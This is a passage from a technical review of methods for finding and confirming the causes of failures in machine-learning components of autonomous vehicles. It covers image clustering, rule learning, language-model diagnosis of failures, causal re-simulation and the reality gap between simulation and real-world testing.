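Suppose a layer had only two neurons, one for eyes and one for mouths. Two images with relevance scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, while an image with scores of (0.1, 0.9) is at least 0.99 from both. HUDD would group the first two images, for which the network relied mostly on the eyes, even if the faces looked nothing alike. Real heatmaps are much larger. One layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, produces 43,264 scores per image.

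HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, but companies often buy networks that they can't modify. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) also points out that only a few neurons may matter for a particular error, so thousands of tiny differences between irrelevant neurons can make the clusters less distinct.

Their alternative, SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), works from the failing images without looking inside the tested network. It passes each image through VGG16, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and takes 512 numbers that describe the image's visual features. It compresses these into a shorter list and then runs DBSCAN, a clustering program that finds regions where many images lie close together. These regions can have any shape, so a series of pictures in which a head turns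 gradually from 40 to 80 degrees could form one long cluster, whereas a method that measures distance from a central image might split it.

With either method, engineers can use the clusters to choose images for retraining. They collect new unlabelled images, the software picks out those that resemble a cluster, and the engineers label only these. Across six networks, retraining with SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35%.

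In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues tested 99 combinations of these techniques on six networks, including ones that detect drowsy drivers, find children left in cars and predict steering angles. They created the causes of failure themselves, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera, so that they could check the clusters against known causes. The best combinations produced clusters in which, on average, 94.3% of the images shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. These combinations also worked when a cause accounted for less than a tenth of the failing images.

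The winning method was similar in design to SAFE, so looking inside the tested network brought no advantage in this experiment. But poor lighting changes the whole image, which makes it easy to find by appearance. A cause that barely alters the image would be harder to find this way, and HUDD might do better on it.

The comparison also covered only networks tested on separate images. In closed-loop simulation, one failing run can contain hundreds of images, and the important one may come long before the crash. A tester could take the first image in each failing run where the network's error exceeded its tolerance and cluster those images, but the comparison didn't include this method.

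### Naming the clusters

Someone has to name each cluster of failures. Attaoui and colleagues describe a network that checks whether car seats are occupied. In one cluster of its failing images, every image shows a child seat with a bag in it. The software returns only the grouped images, so an engineer has to notice the bag, and could reasonably call the cluster "child seats", "bags" or "objects in child seats". Each name would lead to a different set of new training images.

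The Luxembourg group calls its clusters "root cause clusters", but the software shows only that the images in each cluster are similar. Nobody has yet tested for a cause by changing something and checking whether the failure goes away.

In the group's own user study, an analyst needed only five random images per cluster to identify the cause correctly. This result is much better than that of Johnson and colleagues, whose students correctly explained 61% of the software's groups. Some of the gap may come from how obvious the shared feature was, since a bag in a child seat is easy to see, but the features of a photograph that confuse a general object detector may not be.

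A cluster's name can also be incomplete. An engineer may notice that every face in the cluster is turned to the left but miss that the light also comes from one angle. If the network fails only when both are true, the name "faces turned left" covers many images that the network handles well.

### Turning a cluster into a rule

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, tried to get software to write the description. Their method, SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), starts from real photographs. These don't come with a full set of simulator settings, so SEDE searches for settings that would produce similar failures:

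1. Group the failing photographs with HUDD.
2. For each cluster, search for simulator settings that produce images belonging to it. A simulated image belongs if its heatmap is no farther from the cluster's most central photograph than the farthest photograph in the cluster.
3. Near each of these images, search for one that also belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
4. For each failing image, search for one with almost the same settings that the network gets right.
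5. Give the settings of the failing and passing images to PART, a program that learns if-then rules.

The search in step 2 also tries to make the images as different from one another as the cluster allows. Otherwise, it might produce only images of people with blue eyes, and the rule would then mention eye colour even though it doesn't affect the network's output. Step 4 provides the counter-evidence that a reviewer doesn't get from a cluster of failures alone.

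The following rules come from a network that classifies the position of a driver's head. PART reads them from the top and uses the first one that applies:

| Condition | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Head turned left by more than 50.34° | wrong |
| Head turned left by less than 13.34°, or turned right | correct |
| Head tilted by more than 60° and turned left by more than 30° | wrong |
| Head tilted by 60° or less | correct |
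| Anything else | wrong |

An engineer can make sense of the top line, because at that angle the camera barely sees the person's left eye. But the list is more complicated than it needs to be. If the head is turned by between 13.34° and 50.34°, the prediction is "wrong" when the tilt exceeds 60° and "correct" otherwise, so the 30° condition makes no difference. An engineer who assumed it mattered could waste time looking for what happens at 30°.

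SEDE also adds conditions that failing and passing images share. If every image in the example showed a person looking up by more than 10°, the final description would include that too. These shared conditions help mark out the region where failures occur, but because of them a reviewer can't assume every condition in a rule is part of the cause.

The researchers tested SEDE on three networks that monitor people inside cars. Two classify head position, and one locates points on the face such as the corners of the mouth. For each of 26 clusters, they generated 500 simulated images that fitted the rule and measured the network's accuracy on them. They then retrained each network with images generated from the rules and tested it on real photographs:

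| | Head position, simple simulator | Head position, detailed simulator | Points on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Simulated images that fit a rule | 6.2% to 79.8% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 2.0% to 39.2% |
| Real photographs, before retraining | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
| Real photographs, after retraining with SEDE | 56.2% | 69.7% | 86.1% |
| Real photographs, after retraining with random images | 44.3% | 55.6% | 77.4% |

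For 25 of the 26 clusters, accuracy was significantly lower on the images that fitted the rule. The largest drop was about 81 percentage points. At the other extreme, the network was still right on four out of five images that fitted one rule, so a rule may only mark a region where failures are somewhat more common.

Retraining improved one network's accuracy by more than 18 percentage points, the largest gain, but that network still got about 30% of the photographs wrong. Retraining on the same number of random images made two of the three networks worse, so the choice of images clearly mattered. All the test photographs for head position showed the same person. The team also retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs, so the final accuracies are probably slightly too high. The comparison between methods is still fair because they did this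 for every method.

There is less evidence that the rules correctly describe the real failures. The researchers tested the rules on simulated images but didn't collect new photographs that fitted them. The network that locates points on the face got 80% of real photographs right but only 43% of simulated images, so many of its failures on simulated images may occur because the faces look artificial. A rule learned from those failures could describe a weakness of the simulator. The gains on real photographs are indirect evidence that the rules describe some real weaknesses of the network.

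SEDE can only describe causes that the simulator can produce. For four of the original 31 clusters, the search found no simulated image that belonged to the cluster. For a fifth, it found images that belonged but none that made the network fail. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the people in those photographs were wearing jewellery, which the simulator doesn't generate. An engineer can see that the search failed for these clusters, and so knows to look at the photographs.

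A missing cause is more dangerous when it correlates with the simulator's existing settings, as TaxiNet's shadow problem did with clear afternoons. A rule learned from those settings could be accurate and useful for choosing new training images, but it could not include the shadow.

A tester whose failures already come from a simulator knows the settings of every run, so the rule learner can work directly on the table of runs. The tester can usually skip SEDE's search, which took an average of 80 hours with the simple simulator and 400 with the detailed one. If there are too few failures to learn from, the search can generate more.

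### Rules learned from real driving

Some work since HUDD, SAFE and SEDE keeps the readable rules but does not use a simulator. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) learned rules from real driving images, using labels for conditions such as weather, road type and time of day, and measurements such as contrast. Their program groups images around a typical example, such as "clear, city street, daytime, contrast 0.67", and calculates how often perception fails in each group.

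An image belongs to a group by degree. If $d$ is its distance from the typical example and $\sigma$ is the spread of the group, its membership is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{1+d^2/\sigma^2}.$$

An image at distance $\sigma$ has a membership of 0.5, and one three times as far away has 0.1. Graded membership avoids thresholds like 50.34°, which are more precise than the data can support. The program can also update its groups when developers retrain the network, while SEDE would have to repeat its search.

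Salvi and colleagues add a margin of error to each group's failure rate. If perception failed on 5 out of 100 images, the rate is 5%, but the 95% margin is about 4 percentage points either way. The same caution applies to any small failure cluster. The method still depends on the list of conditions, so if nobody labels shadows, no rule will include them.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can name causes of failure that nobody listed in advance. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used them to sort recordings of robots that had failed at a task. Their program starts at the moment of failure and moves backwards and forwards through the video, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then writes down a likely cause. A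 language model sorts the causes into categories several times, with differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit and sets aside any failure that fits none.

Unlike HUDD and SAFE, which group failures before they are explained, this method explains the failures first, so its categories have names from the start, such as "Perception & State Awareness Failures". The later steps use only the written explanations, so they can't correct the error if the model misreads a video.

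*DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model trained on US accident reports to classify simulated crashes by type and by which vehicle was responsible. A program converts each simulated crash into the same short format as the reports, covering the road, the weather, any obstacles and what each vehicle did.

Abboush (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, gave small language models written descriptions of sensor recordings from tests of a petrol engine and had them identify which of six kinds of fault was present. The published results of these systems, and of the one that Seegers and colleagues built for Volvo's driverless mining trucks, are as follows:

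| Work | Task | Test data | Result | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | type of crash | 211 simulated crashes | 96% correct | the researchers' own diagnosis |
| Lu and colleagues | vehicle responsible | the same 211 crashes | 94% correct | the researchers' own diagnosis |
| Abboush | which of six faults | engine sensor recordings | 82% correct | faults injected on purpose |
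| Seegers and colleagues | location of the faulty code | 12 truck incidents | right file among the top three explanations in 10 | the actual repair |
| Gupta and colleagues | why a robot failed | 100 simulated videos | 76% correct | experts' explanations, compared by another language model |
| Gupta and colleagues | why a robot failed | 30 real videos | 57% correct | experts' explanations, compared by another language model |
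| Seegers and colleagues | why a truck failed | 12 truck incidents | acceptable explanation in 9 or 4, depending on the engineer | two engineers who knew the repair |

The models did best when choosing from a short list and worse when explaining a failure in their own words, though the tasks and data differ too much for an exact comparison. *ADSDx* (2025), partly the work of the same research group as *DiaVio*, is a framework for diagnosing accidents involving highly automated driving systems. The description published with its software includes no accuracy figure.

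*DiaVio* agreed with the researchers about who was responsible in 94% of the 211 crashes. A program that always blamed the other vehicle would have scored 76%, because that vehicle was responsible for 161 of them. The published totals imply that in all 13 of its mistakes, *DiaVio* blamed the test car when the researchers had blamed the other vehicle. It therefore kept all 50 crashes for which the test car was responsible, and a reviewer would have had to study 63 crashes instead of 211. Because there were only 50 such crashes, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

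Assigning responsibility for a failure also doesn't identify its technical cause. The description that *DiaVio* receives includes speeds, positions and braking, but nothing from inside the driving system, so *DiaVio* can't distinguish a car that failed to detect a pedestrian from one that detected her but planned badly.

Gupta and colleagues come closer to a full explanation, but their measured results are for robots doing kitchen tasks. They also applied the method to dashcam videos of car crashes, but had no large set of expert explanations to compare the results against. In the kitchen tests, the model received the robot's instructions and planned actions as well as the video. Accuracy on the real videos fell from 57% to about 43% when the frames were taken at regular intervals.

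For the trucks, ordinary programs first search the recording for errors and unusual signals, and a language model condenses these into a timeline. Up to five language-model "analysts" then work separately, each with a different method, and the system ranks an explanation higher if several of them reach it. This system found the right file in 10 of 12 incidents, and a single model with the same tools found it in 8, but with so few incidents the difference may be due to chance. The larger system cost $8.69 per incident and the single model $0.94, both trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

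The truck study also shows that accuracy figures based on code location can't replace a judgement of the explanation itself. In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the developers had changed in the repair, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. In another incident, both engineers accepted an explanation although the system had named none of the 17 files in the repair.

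### Fluent but wrong explanations

The main reason to automate review is the volume of runs. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier test campaign that produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all of them the other vehicle's fault. For their own 211 crashes, two researchers took three days to determine who was responsible and the type of each crash, while *DiaVio* took two hours. Software can also process the runs that passed, which people rarely review.

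Human reviewers are imperfect too, as the results for the students and the Volvo engineers showed. A model that explains 57% or 76% of failures correctly may be no worse than a hurried reviewer, but no published test has compared the two on the same failures of an ML component in a simulator.

A wrong explanation can read as well as a right one. Gupta and colleagues compared five models on the real robot videos. Cosmos-Reason1-7B's explanations were the closest to the experts' by a standard measure of text similarity, but only 13% of them agreed with the experts' in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest similarity and the highest agreement, at 57%. Another language model judged the agreement, so these percentages could be wrong, but a different judging set-up gave Gemini 55%, which suggests that its figure is about right.

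At these rates, software that explained 300 failures would get between 72 and 129 of them wrong, and the reviewer would not know which. The system's ranking of its explanations is not much help. In the truck study, the first explanation that the more lenient engineer found acceptable was usually at the top of the list, but for the stricter engineer the order was no better than random. Across incidents, the system's scores had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings (0.02), although Seegers and colleagues did not design the scores to compare incidents.

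Having a second model check the first doesn't solve the problem yet. Two language models rated the truck explanations that the engineers had rated. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted at least one explanation in five incidents, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least one in nine incidents, the same nine as the lenient engineer. But Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations, and language models can favour their own work. Both models also rated the timelines more generously than the engineers did. Each model found all 12 at least good enough to narrow the search to the right area, while each engineer found nine that good.

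Newer models will probably explain failures better than the ones in these studies, but the improvement will be hard to measure as long as experts disagree about what counts as a correct explanation.

### What a reviewer can hand over

The best candidates are tasks on which people agree, since agreement makes it possible to check the software. Before they settled their differences, the two researchers who judged the simulated crashes had an agreement score of about 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the two engineers who judged the truck explanations. (The studies used slightly different formulas, but the gap is too large for that to matter.)

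Software can therefore reasonably sort crashes by type and responsibility, as long as someone checks a sample of the crashes it discards. *DiaVio* would have discarded 148 crashes. If a reviewer checked 30 of these at random and found no mistakes, as many as one in ten of the rest could still have been discarded by mistake, so a team that can't accept that risk has to check more.

Grouping failing images is also a good task for software, because the best methods kept different causes apart even when some were rare. However, those causes were artificial, and reviewers should still check images near the edges of a cluster and any the software left out.

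Software can also prepare the timeline of a failure. In the truck study, neither engineer rated any of the 12 timelines misleading. A timeline is easier to check than an explanation because each entry refers to something in the recording. For a simulated run, a program could add the true position of every object, which would show when perception first went wrong.

The evidence doesn't support leaving the explanation to software, but software can suggest possible causes. Several suggestions are better than one because the reviewer can compare them. It would be sensible for the reviewer to look at the pictures and write down a suspected cause before reading the software's suggestions, since the truck study showed that an early theory can easily steer a language model, and the same may be true of people. A proposed cause remains a suspicion, whoever proposes it, until someone changes that one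 factor and runs the scenario again.

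## Testing whether a suspected cause is the cause

If every failing run contains a red truck, the truck may have caused the failures, or it may just have been there each time. Looking at more failing runs can't settle the question. In controlled re-simulation, the tester runs a failing scenario again with one thing changed and sees whether it still fails.

An error inside the system shortly before a crash is weak evidence too. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 safe runs of Pylot, an open-source driving system, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. Distorting the perceived outlines of objects by up to 50% caused a failure in only 19% of runs. They also ran two existing search methods on Pylot, which found 363 failures. They could not attribute 237 of these to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors. A reviewer looking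 for an error in a failing run will often find more than one, and some won't have contributed to the failure.

### The "but for" test

A factor $X$ is a "but for" cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. To test this, the tester estimates

$$\Delta=P(\text{fail}\mid X\text{ present})-P(\text{fail}\mid X\text{ removed}),$$

with everything else in the scenario held fixed. If the simulator always gives the same result, two runs are enough. In a flaky simulator, the tester has to repeat both versions. If the scenario fails in 8 of 10 repeats as it stands and in 1 of 10 after the change, the result is convincing, since chance alone would produce a drop that large only about 0.3% of the time.

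The test's result depends on how two factors combine. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, a 2025 study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, describes real examples of both kinds of combination from the driving system Autoware. Autoware searches its lidar data with a neural network that recognises objects and, at the same time, a conventional program that groups nearby points into clusters. Later modules merge the results.

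In one failure, Autoware missed a cyclist who was close to a car. The network didn't recognise the cyclist, and the clustering program merged the cyclist with the car. Correcting either error would have been enough for Autoware to detect the cyclist. In another failure, Autoware missed a traffic cone. The network sometimes failed to detect the cone, and a filter further along the same branch wrongly discarded it. The tester had to correct both errors to get the cone through that branch.

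| What the tester corrects | Cyclist (network and clustering both wrong) | Cone (network and filter both wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | missed | missed |
| The network only | found | missed |
| The other module only | found | missed |
| Both | found | found |

Both errors in the cyclist case pass the "but for" test, so a tester who stopped after finding the first would miss the second. In the cone case, neither error passes on its own, and a tester who corrected only the network could wrongly conclude that the network had been working. When removing a suspected cause changes nothing, the tester should keep it removed and remove the next one too.

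### Changing the scene

The simplest intervention is to reduce a scenario to the objects needed to reproduce the failure. The tester removes one road user or object, runs the scenario again, and restores what was removed only if the failure has disappeared. Each run in the *MoDitector* experiments took about three minutes. At that speed, one pass through 12 objects takes about 35 minutes, while testing all 4,096 combinations would take more than eight days.

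The quick method can give an incomplete answer. Shin and Pennada (2024) point out in *Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that one scenario may contain several separate groups of objects, each enough to cause the failure. Suppose a parked van alone would cause a crash, and so would a cyclist and a pedestrian together. A tester who removes the cyclist first still gets a crash, then removes the pedestrian and is left with only the van, while one who removes the van first is left with the cyclist and the pedestrian. To check for a second group, the tester can restore the full scenario, remove one member of the group already found, and run it again.

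Standard methods for reducing test inputs also assume that adding something to an input never prevents a failure. This assumption can be false on a road, where a slow lorry ahead may keep the car to a speed at which it can stop in time.

Environmental factors are hard to change one at a time. In one of Shin and Pennada's scenarios, switching the weather from clear to rainy prevented a collision, while removing the roadside buildings made no difference. The weather was therefore a cause. But rain changes the light and the look of the road, and possibly the car's speed, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The shadow experiment on the taxiing aircraft was more informative because the team switched off only the shadows.

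Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, automated the search for a change that prevents an accident. Their program replays the accident and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings after which it no longer happens. It can change a vehicle's model, colour, position, angle or speed, remove buildings and plants, and alter the weather. Until shortly before the accident, traffic has to move almost as it did originally:

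$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-\delta}\bigl\lVert A(t)-A'(t)\bigr\rVert<\varepsilon.$$

Here $A(t)$ and $A'(t)$ describe the state of all vehicles and pedestrians in the original and changed runs, $d$ is the time of the accident, $\delta$ is a short period before it, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed difference. Without this rule, the program could prevent most accidents by stopping all traffic.

In one example, the open-source driving system LAV made an emergency stop in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. When the program removed the truck, LAV drove on. In another, Baidu Apollo stopped behind two stationary vehicles although there was room to pass between them, and moving one of them by 5 centimetres got Apollo going again. Such a small change suggests that the gap was close to some limit in the software, which the engineer then has to find.

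### Changing a setting

ROCAS next restores the original scene and searches for the smallest change to the software's settings that prevents the accident. Because Apollo has 1,114 settings, ROCAS first narrows the search to one module. It compares the modules' messages in the accident with those in the accident-free run, and picks the module whose messages diverged first. This reduced the number of settings to search by 86% on average. The whole analysis took a little over two hours, while a search through every module's settings found nothing in 12 hours.

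In the roundabout, a neural network estimated the probability that LAV should brake for a traffic light or a hazard. The red truck raised the estimate to about 0.2, and LAV braked at any estimate above 0.1. Raising this threshold prevented the emergency stop, while raising the maximum speed did not.

The evidence is stronger when a change to the scene and a change to the software support the same explanation. In one collision, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 metres per second as stationary. Apollo's threshold for a stationary object was 0.99. Raising the car's speed to 1.2 prevented the collision, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.5.

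Feng and colleagues sorted 144 simulated accidents into 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. The other two types had no responsible setting. In one of them, another vehicle hit the stationary test car from the side or from behind. The evidence is less varied than one might expect from 144 accidents, because three types account for 116 of them.

Feng and colleagues call the settings they found "misconfigurations", but a setting can be a "but for" cause without being wrong. When LAV stopped for a traffic light that didn't apply to it, ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that threshold might also drive through lights that do apply. The changed settings did better than the originals in 200 further tests, but those tests were slight variations of the original runs and may have included few lights that did apply. Feng and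 colleagues acknowledge that to understand the accident, a person still has to examine how the software uses the setting.

### Replacing a component's output

The taxiing study replaced the network's estimates with true values to check whether the controller was at fault. Wan and colleagues developed this idea into a general procedure for Apollo in 2024. The simulator supplies the true positions of objects in place of perception, their scripted future paths in place of prediction, and the car's true position in place of localisation. In place of control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. There is no ideal planner to use as a substitute, and anyone who had one wouldn't need to test their own. The procedure is as follows:

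1. Replace every component except planning. If the failure still occurs, attribute it to planning.
2. Otherwise, replace the other components one at a time until the failure disappears.
3. For that component, find the last output that mattered. Correct its outputs from halfway through the run onwards. If the failure disappears, try a later starting point, and if it doesn't, try an earlier one.

A component that runs ten times a second produces 1,200 outputs in two minutes, so step 3 needs about 11 runs. The result is the last moment when correct outputs could still have prevented the failure. For planning faults, the tool instead reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule.

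The tool identified the right component for all eight real bugs in the test, but seven of the eight were in planning, so a program that always answered "planning" would have scored almost as well. Faults that the researchers injected into all five components provide better evidence. For these faults, the tool identified the right component every time and the right message in all but one case.

One of the planning bugs seems to be the same one that made Apollo stop behind two stationary vehicles. After attributing it to planning, the researchers compared the code that ran in a failing case with the code that ran in a passing case, which narrowed some 400,000 lines down to 53. The problem was that Apollo leaves a fixed margin beside an obstacle instead of adapting it to the situation. ROCAS identified the same setting but suggested a different repair, which prevented the stop by cutting the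 margin from 0.6 to 0.2.

The result of a replacement test depends on what replaces the module's output. *MoDitector* searches for crashes in which only one module made an error, and found an average of 216.7 of them in Pylot, compared with 79.0 for the best existing method. To check that the blamed module was responsible, the researchers replaced its output and ran each crash again. Substituting correct output prevented 89.2% of the crashes attributed to perception and 89.3% of those attributed to prediction. The figure was 100% for planning and control, but the substitute there was immediate braking, which can prevent a crash whatever caused it. The 100% is therefore very weak evidence that the planner or controller was at fault.

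The perception and prediction results are better evidence, but they are also limited because *MoDitector* counts only errors in the last half second before a crash. At Tempe, the errors began more than five seconds before impact.

**The substitute also has to cover every route the information takes.** In one Autoware failure, the car mistook a ramp for an obstacle and stopped. Correcting the object-recognition modules made no difference, because the planner was also reading the unfiltered lidar points directly. A tester who assumed the planner used only the list of objects could have spent a long time looking for a fault in the planner's decisions.

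### Working from a recording

Re-simulation needs a scenario that the team can replay. After an incident on a real site, the team may have only a recording, so Seegers and colleagues designed their system for mining trucks to work without re-running anything.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier program for analysing recordings and tests it on simulated Apollo accidents. ACAV first removes the parts of the recording unrelated to the accident, which shortened recordings by 62%. It then checks what remains against driving rules from California and looks for five kinds of event, such as a wrong prediction or an unsafe plan. It found at least one such event in 103 of 110 accidents. But it found one kind, "vehicle out-of-control", 103 times. If it counted each kind once per accident, this event was present in all 103 of those accidents and wouldn't help to tell them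 apart.

For one collision at a junction, ACAV listed a wrong prediction, a bad decision to overtake and skidding. All three may have occurred, but the list doesn't show which of them the collision depended on. To find out, someone would have to correct each one in turn and rerun the scenario after each correction.

Zheng, Li and colleagues also avoid re-simulation in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026). Their system, HINT, uses language models to suggest a faulty module and check the suggestion against the recording. The models check whether the module's output made sense given its inputs and whether it fits what the later modules did, which helps separate the original error from its effects. HINT then compares the module's code with its design documents to find the faulty part.

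HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. Its top five suggestions included the right section of code for seven bugs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, achieved this for five, but with only nine bugs, the difference could be due to chance. On 63 injected faults, the rates were 67% for HINT and 29% for Claude Code. Giving Claude Code the scripts that HINT uses to check recordings raised its rate to 56%.

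None of these 72 test cases involved a fault in perception, so they provide little evidence about failures of a camera network. However, the researchers confirmed each fault with a "but for" test of the code itself, which other teams can copy whenever they have a candidate repair. The researchers kept a case only if the scenario failed with the faulty code and passed with the correct code, and they ran each one at least three times.

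### Several faults at once

The procedure of Wan and colleagues assumes that only one component is at fault, and HINT makes a similar assumption. Wang, Zhou and colleagues dropped this assumption for perception systems that combine several sensors. Their method, interventional root cause analysis (IRCA), starts where two branches of the system merge. It replaces the output of the shorter branch with the correct output and checks whether the merged result is now right. If it is, IRCA looks for the fault in that branch. If not, it moves on to the others. Within a branch, it corrects the first half of the modules to see whether the second half still causes the failure, and then tests the first half separately.

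When the researchers injected two faults, IRCA found 90% of the faulty modules. Their implementation of the procedure from Wan and colleagues found 43%, because it stops at the first fault. With a single fault, IRCA found 97.5% and the other procedure found 91%. IRCA took only about four minutes per failure when there were two faults.

IRCA is designed to find one set of faults whose repair is enough to fix the failure. When the researchers scored it on finding every such set in the full camera and lidar system, its score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly blamed modules, fell from 97% to 78%. An engineer who only wants to repair the failure may not mind, but one assessing how reliable each module is would need the full list.

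Wang, Zhou and colleagues write that they have not come across faults that must combine to cause a failure. That may be true of faults along a single branch, but in their cyclist example, Autoware missed the cyclist only because both branches failed. Faults that combine across perception and planning are harder to find. Ten modules have 45 pairs to test, and 1,024 combinations in all.

### A planner tuned to flawed perception

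Component substitution can also mislead when developers have adjusted one component to compensate for another. Suppose a perception system makes vehicles look half a metre too wide on each side but gets the width of cyclists right. The developers want the car to pass everything with 0.8 metres to spare. They test it mostly among parked vehicles and find that a planning margin of 0.3 metres produces that gap. The car then passes a cyclist with only 0.3 metres to spare, and the run fails.

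If the tester replaces perception with true values, the run still fails, so step 1 of the procedure attributes it to planning. That is correct for this run, but the planner's margin is low only because perception was wrong about vehicles. The table gives the real gap for each combination:

| | Perception as it is | True widths |
|---|---|---|
| Planning margin of 0.3 m | vehicles 0.8 m, cyclists 0.3 m | vehicles 0.3 m, cyclists 0.3 m |
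| Planning margin of 0.8 m | vehicles 1.3 m, cyclists 0.8 m | vehicles 0.8 m, cyclists 0.8 m |

Raising the margin alone protects cyclists but makes the car refuse gaps between vehicles even when it could easily fit through. Correcting perception alone makes the car pass vehicles too closely. Only changing both gives the intended result. None of the tools described here tests all four combinations, so a team that suspects this problem would have to test them by hand, and should include scenarios that currently pass. Worse performance with perfect perception than with the system's own can be a sign of this problem.

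### Networks with no parts to replace

An end-to-end network produces no list of objects for the tester to correct. ROCAS can still identify which object triggered a failure in such a system, but it can't identify a module or a setting as the cause. *MoDitector* and HINT don't cover end-to-end systems. The same difficulty can arise inside a modular system. LAV's braking network, for example, outputs only a probability, so a tester can't check directly whether it mistook the red truck for a red light.

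The tester can still change the scene, for example by painting the truck blue or replacing it with a red van. They could also adapt step 3 of the procedure by letting a reliable controller take over the steering partway through the run, to find the last moment when correct steering would have prevented the failure. The images from just before that moment are probably the most useful to examine.

To test whether the training data caused the failure, the team has to retrain the network with different data and keep everything else the same, as the taxiing study did. Networks trained on identical data can still behave differently if their random starting values differ, so it's worth training several copies of each version before attributing an improvement to the data.

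### Interventions that create impossible situations

A perfect substitute can use information that no real component could obtain. For example, the simulator's list of objects may include a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van. If the tester passes that list to the planner, the car may slow down in time, and the tester will attribute the original crash to perception, although no camera could have detected the pedestrian. Ideal prediction has the same problem because it uses the path that another car will take. If that car swerves without warning, the tester will wrongly blame the prediction module for not predicting the swerve.

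A fairer substitute would include only objects that the sensors could detect, and would predict each object's movement only from what it had done so far. It should also keep the original timing, since an instant output removes the component's delay as well as its errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues made their substitute messages arrive at the same rate as the originals.

Changes to the scene can be unrealistic too. A sunny runway without shadows doesn't exist, and a network may react to such a picture in ways unrelated to the suspected cause. One check is to remove the factor in a second, more natural way. The tester could remove shadows by adding cloud, for example, although that also changes the light. Another check is to add the suspected cause to a run that passes. If LAV also stops when the tester puts the red truck in a different roundabout, the truck becomes a more convincing explanation.

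### What a confirmed cause allows an engineer to say

A successful test supports a claim about one scenario, one version of the software and one simulator. After removing the red truck, an engineer can say that LAV stopped in this roundabout because of the truck. To claim that red trucks generally make LAV stop, the engineer would have to repeat the test with other trucks and on other roads, and report how often removing the truck changed the result.

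The claim also has to stay at the level where the engineer made the change:

| Change that removed the failure | What the engineer can say | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the red truck | the truck triggered the stop (environment) | whether its colour, shape or position mattered |
| Correcting the output of perception | the crash depended on errors in perception (component) | whether the network or the code around it made the errors |
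| Raising the braking threshold | the stop depended on the threshold (design) | whether the new value is safe elsewhere |
| Retraining on different images, with all else the same | the original images contributed to the failure (training data) | which of the new images made the difference |

Mixing up these levels can lead to the wrong repair. One of the real bugs that Zheng and colleagues used made Apollo stay behind an almost stationary vehicle that it had room to overtake, because the prediction module wrongly expected the vehicle to get in the way. The fault was in a filter, ordinary code that discarded valid predictions for nearby vehicles, and the developers fixed it by correcting one condition. Replacing the module's output with the vehicle's true path would probably also have removed the failure, and an engineer who saw that might have collected more data to retrain the module's neural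 networks instead.

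## Checking whether simulated failures occur in the real world

Re-simulation can confirm a cause only inside the simulator. To find out whether the real machine would fail for the same reason, engineers have to recreate the scenario with real equipment and compare the results. This is slow and expensive, so most teams can check only a small share of their simulated failures.

### Where the gap enters

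Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, and the reality gap can arise in any of them. Most of the examples below come from two studies that ran matching tests in simulation and with real vehicles. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a full-size car on a test track in California. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used a small car in two rooms.

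- Scene: the simulated car on the test track turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope well.
- Other road users: a simulated pedestrian sets off at an exact moment. On the track, someone had to start a pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.
- Sensors: simulated lidar may return fewer points than real lidar, and rendered images may lack the noise and changing light of real ones.
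- Localisation: an error in the GPS position can make the real car start from a slightly different place.
- Vehicle dynamics: given the same throttle commands, the small car travelled 30% farther in simulation than in reality. The radius of its left turns was 45% too small, but that of its right turns was only 14% too small.
- Computing hardware: the driving software ran on one computer in the full-size car and on a different one in simulation, which can change when its outputs arrive.

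Differences between simulation and reality are more likely to affect a cause that reviewers find in rendered images than one they find in planning logic. A planner works from short messages, such as an object's position and speed, and the same code handles those messages in the simulator and in the car. Apollo's mistake of treating a slow-moving car as stationary would recur on a real road if perception reported the same speed, so the main uncertainty is how often that would happen. A camera network receives thousands of pixel values, and a rendered picture never has quite the same values as a real one. The network may therefore fail because of a texture or a hard edge that no real camera would record.

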